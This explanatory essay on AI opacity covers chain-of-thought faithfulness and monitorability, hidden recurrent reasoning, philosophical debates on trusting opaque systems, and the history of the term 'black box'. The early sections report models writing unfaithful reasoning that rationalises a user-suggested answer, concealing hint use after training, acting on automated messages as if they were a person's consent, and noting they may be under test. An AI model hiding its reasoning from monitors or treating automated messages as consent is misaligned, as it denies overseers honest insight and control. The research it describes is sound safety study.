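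The same study also found unfaithful reasoning written before an answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the model's written steps matched its activations, which represented the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily calculate, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Since the last step was to multiply by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to fit it, whereas changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not affect the result.

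### Planting a hint

Researchers can also look for this kind of reasoning without analyzing activations. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests like this on a model the company released in September. In one set of health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for them. Astra's reasoning was less revealing on this test than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although its final answers acknowledged the added material more often. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic's latest system cards consistently record some unfaithful reasoning, though less in the more powerful models.

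Young's much broader experiment covered 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a suggested answer that invited flattery, a visual pattern that gave the answer away, and an answer placed in metadata. For the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, Young used a text-matching program and a panel of three language models to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

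The rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. The method is less precise than the decimals imply. In related work, Young judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The six hints come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, training rewarded a model for using hints. The model used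 them more, but its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

The 25 percent rate measures how often Claude's reasoning mentioned a single influence that researchers chose in advance, so it doesn't show that the other 75 percent of the reasoning was false. A chain of thought could mention that influence and be wrong about everything else, or omit it and still be a fair account of how the model ruled out two of the four options. An omission doesn't show an intention to deceive either. A model can copy a letter from its prompt without writing any steps, so it hardly needs the written reasoning to reach that answer.

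The choice of hints also matters a great deal. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model's reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. An average over both kinds would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

Hint experiments also show that a chain of thought can contain information that the final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4 percent of cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer didn't. In 11.8 percent, neither did. Young interprets a similar gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But someone who reads only the final answer will miss the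 hint in most cases where it had an influence.

### Useful but fragile

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues made the best-known case for keeping models' reasoning readable. They argued that models have to write out at least some of their reasoning on hard enough problems, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before a model carries it out.

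Reading a model's written reasoning only helps if the words have their usual meanings. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, quotes a simple reason to expect that they do: developers train language models to predict human writing, so a model's use of a word in its reasoning starts out close to how people use it.

The hint experiments seem to weaken this argument, but Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR replied in 2025 that reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" by such tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites their work and a study by Emmons and colleagues for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. For example, if a hint gave the answer as a calculation too long to do in one pass through the layers, a model that used the hint would have to write out some of the calculation, and a reader could see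 it.

In evaluations reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, a second model tries to work out what Astra did and why. It does substantially better when it can read Astra's reasoning than when it sees only the actions and final output. In simulated hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute describes in the same system card, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A log of its actions alone would not show whether Astra had mistaken these messages for a person's consent, but in some cases it had identified them as automated in its raw reasoning.

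A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of a problem when it mentions one than it is of safety when it doesn't. If the reasoning describes a message as automated and then treats it as permission, investigators have something definite to look into. But a model may not need to write down a suspicious reason for its answer, so reasoning that contains nothing suspicious doesn't rule one out.

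Korbak and colleagues warned that this source of information might not last, partly because of how models are trained. If developers penalize a model for writing about a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its text and still carry it out. If they reward only correct answers, the writing can become hard for people to understand, because nothing in the training keeps it intelligible. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents included plain-language "translations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

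Models may also come to depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought reveal substantially less than those of earlier models, mostly because they are shorter and leave out or weaken the relevant evidence. Some are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows when Astra writes more, but it persists in a few tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models could. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before, measured by how long they take a person.

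More than one company has seen this decline. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes of the decline in monitorability. They found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training can also solve more problems without writing out steps. This suggests that the decline is partly a side effect of progress, since calculations that an earlier model had to write out may fit in a single pass through a newer model's layers. The team used imperfect proxies for how much the text reveals, but expects models to become harder to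 monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

This weakens the METR reply without refuting it. Reasoning may remain faithful on problems that are hard for the model, but there will be fewer such problems.

### Reasoning without words

All language models do some reasoning in their activations, as Haiku did when computing the sum. This reasoning is limited in an ordinary model because each token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text.

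Developers can loosen that limit in several ways. One is to feed a list of activations back into the model as its next input, in place of a token. Another is to send the activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Researchers call the second design a looped or recurrent-depth transformer (the transformer is the standard design for language models). More loops allow more steps between one token and the next, none of which appear in the chain of thought.

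At least one released model already uses loops. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its stack of 22 layers twice, which is similar to having 44 layers except that the second 22 reuse the weights of the first. Raschka thinks people have exaggerated the importance of this, and two loops do seem fairly harmless, since a person who reads the model's reasoning is no worse off than with an ordinary 44-layer model. Running the stack ten times would be more of a concern, because 220 layers of computation would then separate each word from the next.

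The alarm Raschka had in mind began in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces a statement by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

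The statement is consistent with a few loops but not with long hidden deliberation. Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed that Astra uses looping, and that nobody had confirmed that any frontier model reasons in activations instead of text. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Once a company has a looped model that works, it could be tempted to add more loops, and competitors might do the same.

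If developers moved most reasoning out of words, people could still inspect the activations and use methods for describing neurons, but they would have to interpret what they can now just read.

### Readable text that users don't get

Most people who use a reasoning model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't read its full reasoning, even when it is in plain English. OpenAI has withheld the raw text since it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and shows a summary instead. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but introduced summaries with Claude 4 a few months later. Google made a similar change to Gemini that spring. In November 2026 Davies and Bearman were still urging these companies to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning.

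When a company withholds a model's written reasoning, the opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity, because the company has a readable text and could show it. DeepSeek showed this text for R1 in January 2025. 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes R1 as the first mainstream reasoning model to give developers its complete original chain of thought. The developer of an open-weight model can't withhold the text, since anyone can run the model.

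The fear that competitors will train on the text makes commercial sense, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. A rival could collect millions of worked solutions and copy an expensive ability cheaply. Davies and Bearman accept this concern as legitimate. They also accept the safety concern that a chain of thought sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. For instance, a model might go through the steps of making a poison before refusing to explain them.

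In its o1 announcement, OpenAI gave a further reason for not showing users the model's raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor that reasoning unaltered, so it could not train it to be polite or follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. This argument has merit. If every customer could read the raw text, a company would be under constant pressure to clean it up, and training a model to write presentable reasoning makes the reasoning less informative. But OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its considerations in the same announcement, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

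When users see a summary of a model's reasoning, another model writes the summary and may leave out an important sentence, such as a statement that the answer came from a hint. Users who see only the summary can't compare it with the original, so they have to trust both that the summary matches the reasoning and that the reasoning matches the computation.

None of the companies' reasons for withholding raw chains of thought applies strongly to a trusted evaluator who agrees to keep the text confidential, and developers make exceptions. METR received raw chains of thought from the companies that took part in its pilot assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when a specific safety question justifies it.

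Access to models' reasoning is still uneven. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra before its release and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In 41.1 percent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, the reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test. Apollo could not compare this rate with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, because it did not have access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

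## Whether an opaque system can be trusted, and the comparison with human minds

Most people who rely on AI see even less of its workings than Apollo's testers did. A doctor who uses an AI tool to read scans may see a verdict and a highlighted patch of the image, and has to decide whether to act on them. Philosophers had already asked a similar question about computer simulations. Durán and Formanek describe a skeptical worry that comes down to a short argument:

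1. A person is justified in relying on an output only if someone can give the grounds for it.
2. Nobody can give the grounds for the output of an opaque system.
3. So nobody is justified in relying on the output of an opaque system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep using weather forecasts, which come from simulations too long to check by hand, has to reject one of the premises. Which one to reject depends on what "grounds" means. If it means the steps that produced the output, the first premise sets a very demanding standard. If it means any good reason to think the output is right, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is often false.

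### Trusting a track record

Durán and Formanek reject the demand for steps and defend computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers are justified in believing a computer's results if the process behind them is reliable, meaning it usually gives trustworthy results. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. A customer can rely on the machine without knowing how it works.

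In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists should also have reasons for calling a process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons, none of which requires anyone to follow the whole computation: tests of the program against its equations and of its results against the world, agreement between models that work differently, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment, which they consider rather weak by itself.

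Being able to follow a system's computation may not be enough to justify trusting it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses an algorithm that sorts suspects into criminals and non-criminals. Someone who asked only for transparency could accept its classifications after seeing how it works, but someone who asked for evidence of reliability would reject them.

The tests may themselves depend on something unreliable. A simulation that needs random numbers can go wrong if the program that supplies them produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek therefore want everything in this chain of dependence to be reliable, but admit they can't say where the chain ends. This seems a weak objection to computers in particular, because someone who checks one thermometer against another has the same problem.

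Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system if the system is reliable, but that this doesn't settle what she should do. A correct diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer, for instance, doesn't show whether an 85-year-old patient should have surgery.

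### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019 from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. They have prescribed both drugs because patients got better.

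London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory predicted that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. London concludes that doctors should care most about a system's accuracy, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients enough to make up for their extra mistakes.

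The comparison is persuasive against the first premise, since few people would say that every aspirin prescription before the 1970s was unjustified. But it supports AI tools less than it seems to. Aspirin is the same molecule from one decade to the next, so old evidence about it remains useful. Developers can replace a model within months, and the new version may make different mistakes.

London still requires evidence before a model is trusted. He wants regulators to limit each system to specific uses, as they do with drugs, and to require tests on varied data, trials comparing it with current care, and further checks once hospitals are using it. A hospital that buys a tool based only on the vendor's accuracy figure has not met this standard.

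### When conditions change

A track record is evidence of how reliable a system is under the conditions in which the record was collected. Suppose a tool reads 900 scans from new machines and gets 98 percent right, then reads 100 from old machines and gets 60 percent right. Its overall accuracy is 94.2 percent, but that figure greatly overstates its accuracy for a patient whose hospital has an old machine. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) accordingly describes reliability as giving "defeasible" reasons to use an output, meaning that new information can override them.

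In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

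More testing on similar records would not have revealed the danger, because the model was right about those records. The researchers could see the pattern in a readable model, and they preferred such a model to a more accurate neural network because they could correct how it handled asthma.

London replies that the data could be used to predict who would die under normal care, and that the prediction was correct for that question. The mistake would be to use it to answer a different one. That is true, but somebody has to notice that the question has changed. A trial in real hospitals might have exposed the problem, though it might also have harmed some patients.

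Testing can reveal a failure without showing what caused it. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model, trained on simulated galaxies, that could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10 percent from a single galaxy. But models trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and because the models were opaque, researchers could not easily find out what they relied on.

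### A decision about one person

A system's reliability is measured over many cases, but a person who contests a decision cares about her own case. If a lender's model is right 95 percent of the time, the lender has good reason to believe that a refused applicant would not have repaid. The applicant may still be among the 5 percent it gets wrong, and she can't use the accuracy figure to show that.

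The decision may also rest on a typing mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers a form with more than 130 entries, like the COMPAS questionnaire. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Someone must be able to find the errors and work out whether they affected the decision.

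The first premise is therefore false as a general rule about belief, but something close to it is plausible for decisions that people have a right to challenge. Doboszewski and Elder are similarly willing to trust some opaque methods in astronomy, where a mistake is unlikely to harm anyone seriously, but see good reasons to prefer readable models in criminal sentencing, where a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision.

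### Partial explanations

Researchers have developed many tools for explaining, at least partly, why an opaque system gave its output, whereas the second premise depends on the assumption that nobody can. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model near that input. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the input's features. For a refused loan, it might attribute most of the result to missed payments and a little to income.

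These tools can uncover problems. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes an image classifier that mistook snowy landscapes for wolves because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. But Demichelis doubts that such methods will ever fully explain a neural network, and thinks people should expect only partial interpretations.

Rudin is harsher, and writes that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell when. She also shows two heat maps for a photograph of a husky, each highlighting the parts of the image that supposedly support a different label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

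This argument goes too far, because an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. A road map that leaves out the footpaths can still show the roads accurately. But Rudin's objection holds for explanations that only imitate a model's answers. For example, a formula that uses race might reproduce the scores of a model that uses only age and criminal record, because these are correlated with race in the data. The formula would give a defendant a false account of why he got his score.

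*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a medical review, notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in a system, lower it or leave it unchanged. A doctor may trust a tool more after seeing a heat map without having learned anything about whether the tool is right.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. She argues that with structured data, such as a table of ages and past convictions, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. She has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also discusses this rule.

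Readable models can also help people improve their data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On the same data, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing and correct mistakes in the records.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models do so well. Many prediction problems are noisy, meaning the same facts can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may leave prison, and only one is arrested again. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from those facts, so a complicated model can learn little more from them than a simple one. Noisy problems also tend to have many different models with about the same accuracy,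 and some of these are likely to be simple.

This reasoning doesn't extend to every kind of AI. Rudin says that enormously complex neural networks now dominate vision and language, where the right answer is usually much less random; a picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Nobody has a model simple enough to fit on an index card that can also write a computer program. Her argument is therefore a strong one against using an opaque model to set bail, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do with a chatbot.

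The evidence on whether readable models are less accurate is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites research by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, where readable models were somewhat less accurate than opaque ones. It also cites a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy, and that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

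In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) quantitatively tested the alternative of keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. They turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gave for every feature. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, the sum should be close to the model's own predictions.

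They tried this with four types of opaque model on 13 real datasets. They measured accuracy by how often a predictor scored a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. The black boxes did this 91.7 percent of the time, a readable model 90.0 percent, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations 89.5 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Selbæk and Hammer say this is some evidence against Rudin's position, because people can keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the readable one would have shown them.

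The results could also support Rudin. The readable model ranked only 17 fewer pairs correctly in every thousand, which many people would accept in exchange for seeing exactly how it works. The SHAP predictor reproduced only about 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, so the explanations left out much of what the models were doing. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover whether people can contest a decision, which is one of Rudin's main concerns.

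### A proof that a machine can check

Sometimes people can check an answer without any explanation of where it came from. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can check by multiplying, whether the person who said so worked it out or guessed.

AI systems now produce much harder results that people can check in this way. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, The New York Times, 2026). The hypothesis concerned puzzles in which a solver sets yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in up to three ways. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026)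 that the result came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how they found it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, for example that it defines running time properly. They also have to trust Lean, but the part that checks the steps is small enough for experts to read, and mathematicians use it for many other proofs.

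The second premise is false here even though the model is opaque. The reasons to believe the result are in the proof, so mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing which activations led to it, though they may still be curious about how the model found the idea.

### Images of a black hole

Black hole imaging is different because nobody can compare the picture with the black hole itself. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and each pair supplies a little information about the source. With so few telescopes, many images fit the data. Software fills the gaps by making assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth.

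Astronomers therefore have to check the images indirectly. They run several methods that make different assumptions, and trust the features that appear in all of them. The ring around the black hole in the galaxy M87 appeared with every method, but the positions of its bright spots changed from one method to another.

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could use opaque methods in the same way. The training data should cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers should keep track of possible biases and first test a method on objects they have already studied. If they then use it to discover something new, the result should agree with independent methods. Under these conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to explain what happens inside the network.

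This approach reaches its limit with PRIMO, a machine-learning method that has produced a sharper image of the M87 black hole. By training on 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, PRIMO learned which fine details tend to accompany the coarser features that the telescopes can see. The detail it adds is too fine for the telescopes to resolve, so no independent method can confirm it, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on it.

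PRIMO isn't a neural network, and its algorithm is comparatively easy to understand. One of the main worries about it concerns the simulations it learned from. For the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, no single simulation matched all 11 properties that astronomers had observed. They couldn't tell whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods were to blame. Making the algorithm easier to understand would not solve this problem.

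Other results in astronomy are much easier to check. A neural network searched the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails and found 2,487 possible trails that volunteers had missed. Scientists examined them and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 percent. Doboszewski and Elder present this as a trustworthy use of an opaque method, but the trust depends heavily on the scientists' review. Anyone who accepted the network's list unchecked would have included hundreds of trails that the scientists did not confirm.

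### Are human minds black boxes too?

If people should not rely on a system whose workings nobody can explain, it is hard to see why they should rely on each other. A judge cannot report what her neurons did while she decided on a sentence. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often apply a double standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

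Zerilli and colleagues think that AI systems should explain their decisions as people normally do, by giving reasons such as "he had missed three payments". Nobody asks people for an account of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think that laws requiring details of a system's internal design may likewise require more than is useful.

There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. This resembles experiments in which a hint changes a language model's answer but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

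People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. The tasks were assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, evaluating video interviews, and diagnosing a disease from scans. Half the participants read about a judge, recruiter or radiologist doing the task, and half read about an algorithm doing it.

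All participants rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some did so right away, while others first had to explain the process in detail. Trying to explain something often makes people realize how little they know about it.

| Task | Human, rated right away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated right away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
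|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Evaluating interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for humans much more than the ratings for algorithms. Among those who had to explain, the average rating was 2.13 points lower for judges and 0.93 points lower for the algorithm. The difference between the drops for humans and algorithms was statistically significant in all three experiments but modest, accounting for about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in ratings after setting aside the other effects.

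Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people assume that other humans decide the way they would themselves. To test this, they told some of the 400 participants in a new study that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. Participants who heard it was easy lost 1.38 points of confidence about the judge when they tried to explain the process, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was hard. The message made no significant difference to their confidence about the algorithm.

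Another 400 participants considered either a radiologist or an algorithm. Some first wrote about how they differed from the one they were considering. Among those who didn't, confidence fell by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. Among those who did, it fell by 0.36 and 0.65 points, respectively, and the difference was no longer significant.

These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how well they understood it. They show that people overestimate their understanding of human decisions, but not that humans and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Even after trying to explain the process, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. They might have been partly right, since they had spent their lives predicting other people.

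### Questioning people and holding them responsible

The usual reply to the double-standard argument is that we can question people and hold them responsible. A patient can ask her doctor whether he considered her kidney disease, and he can recheck the results and change his mind. She can also question a chatbot, but its answer may not reflect what produced its advice. The doctor's answer may be inaccurate too, so the reply needs stronger support than the claim that people know their own minds.

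Stating a reason commits a person to it. If a judge writes that she gave a long sentence because of the defendant's record, a higher court can decide whether the record justified it, and lawyers can ask her to treat the next defendant the same way. They can do this even if something else influenced her. A court could assess a model's stated reasons too, but it would need tests to find out whether the model applied the same reasons in other cases.

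In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that humans, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, which is one reason to keep people involved in important decisions. They recognize that human involvement isn't enough by itself, because the person in charge may not understand the system or may have no time to step in. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of AI diagnoses a day could take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of catching.

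Models are easier to test than people in some ways. A tester can submit the same job application to a model twice, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether the score changes, whereas a recruiter might remember the first application. But a model's mistakes can be harder to catch. If every hospital in a region uses the same model, its mistakes will be the same everywhere, and asking it again is unlikely to reveal them. Doctors don't all make the same mistakes, so a second doctor may notice what the first one missed.

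## What people mean when they call AI a black box

Calling AI a black box conveys little about AI if the term also applies to a judge's brain and an aspirin tablet. The term's meaning has also changed. Engineers in the 1940s used it for a part whose insides they could safely ignore, while most people who apply it to AI today are complaining that they can't see the inside or can't make sense of it.

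### Sealed cases and simplified circuits

Nobody is sure where the term "black box" comes from. The historian Philipp von Hilgers traces it to a sealed black case that the physicist Edward Bowen took from Britain to North America in 1940, according to a summary of his research in *Black Boxes* (Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle, 2020). The case held a prototype of the cavity magnetron, a device that made sharper radar beams possible by producing powerful radio waves a few centimeters long. Borbach's *Delay* also describes the magnetron traveling in a plain black box, with a British mission that reached the United States in September 1940.

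Geitz and colleagues find a more mundane origin plausible than the alternative. In 1934 Harold Black, an engineer working for Bell Laboratories, developed a feedback circuit for amplifying signals, and the device became known as "Black's box". Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, traces the idea to a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. It is still unclear whether the black box began as an object or a concept.

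Bowen's case was a black box because its contents were secret, though the people who had built the magnetron knew what was inside. Engineers also had an everyday reason to think in terms of boxes. A radio designer would represent a loudspeaker on paper as a simple circuit with the same inputs and outputs, rather than calculate how its cardboard vibrates. The behavior of radar parts was far harder to calculate, and the parts changed constantly, so wartime engineers badly needed the same shortcut.

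Engineers continued to treat devices as black boxes after the war. The entry for *black box* on the etymology site Wordorigins quotes advice from a 1949 article in Bell's technical journal that engineers could use a transistor in a circuit without knowing its physics. Any black box with the same electrical behavior would do.

### A method for studying what nobody can open

The phrase reached other sciences through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, cyberneticians in the 1950s and 1960s took the concept from electronic engineers and used it in many fields, including to model the human brain.

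The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the black box. He imagines an engineer who receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output and has to deduce what he can about its contents. This sometimes happened in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Doctors testing the speech of a patient with brain damage face a similar problem, as does a child learning how a door handle moves a latch.

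Ashby's method is to change the inputs, write down what happens, and look for regularities. In one of his examples, the box has two input settings, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter records both at 17 successive moments. The record starts αg, αj, αf, αf, αf, βf, βh. Sorting all 16 changes by what came before gives this table of the output that came next:

| Input setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
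|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

No entry in the record contradicts another, so the box behaves like a machine, and the experimenter can predict its next output in seven of the eight situations. The experimenter can't predict the eighth because the output was never g while the input was β. According to Ashby, anyone studying a black box can learn whatever they can get by rearranging the record, "all that, and nothing more."

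The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, contrasted the black box with a white box in the preface he added to *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) in 1961. A white box is a circuit that engineers have built to a known plan. To imitate an unknown device, an engineer feeds the same random noise into it and into a set of white boxes, then compares the outputs. The comparison shows how much each white box should contribute, and the white boxes can adjust their own contributions. Together they end up doing what the black box does, although their internal structure may be completely different.

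Wiener's scheme is surprisingly close to how developers train a neural network. But he called the self-adjusting machine the *white* box, since engineers had designed every part of it for a purpose. Developers know what each neuron in a trained network calculates but often not what it is for, so the self-adjusting machine is now called the black box.

### Insides that people choose to forget

Behaviorist psychologists used a version of this method. They studied which stimuli led to which responses and left thoughts and feelings out of their explanations. Ashby was more willing to draw conclusions about internal workings. The psychologist in his example watches a rat in a maze to deduce something about its nervous system.

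Programmers ignore the inside of a function for convenience. *Looking inside the black box* (Attar, Buresch and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation of this practice: a programmer who uses a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius has to know what it does, but shouldn't have to know how. In many cases she could read the function's code in a minute.

Flight recorders are an exception among things called black boxes. They are usually bright orange, and investigators value them because they can open them after a crash. The name comes from an older habit of calling electronic equipment black boxes.

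In a 1999 definition that Geitz and colleagues quote, the French sociologist Bruno Latour described blackboxing as the process that makes scientific and technical work "invisible by its own success." When a machine works, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out, and they come to forget what is inside. One of his examples was an overhead projector, which seems like a single object until it breaks down and repairers gather around its parts.

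Latour's idea fits AI products in one respect, which is that a chatbot that works smoothly gives people little reason to think about who made it or how. It fits technical opacity much less well. Latour describes machines that become obscure when they succeed and whose parts become visible again when they fail. When a language model fails, its developers can examine every weight and still not find the cause.

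### How a method became a complaint

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) traces worries about opacity in AI back to the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1974. McCarthy complained mainly about other researchers, who would announce that a program had done something new without coherently explaining how it worked, even though they could have.

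Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* later popularized the phrase among critics of companies that keep their methods secret from customers. Smith's *Against The Black Box* (2016) traces the black box from a problem-solving tool in electrical engineering to an instrument of power and control. People then also applied the phrase to neural networks, whose results even their own developers couldn't explain.

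People use "black box" for three different situations. Ashby's engineer chose to ignore the inside of the box in order to get on with the work. In Pasquale's case, a company decided that its customers would not see inside. With a large neural network, even the company cannot choose to know what happens inside.

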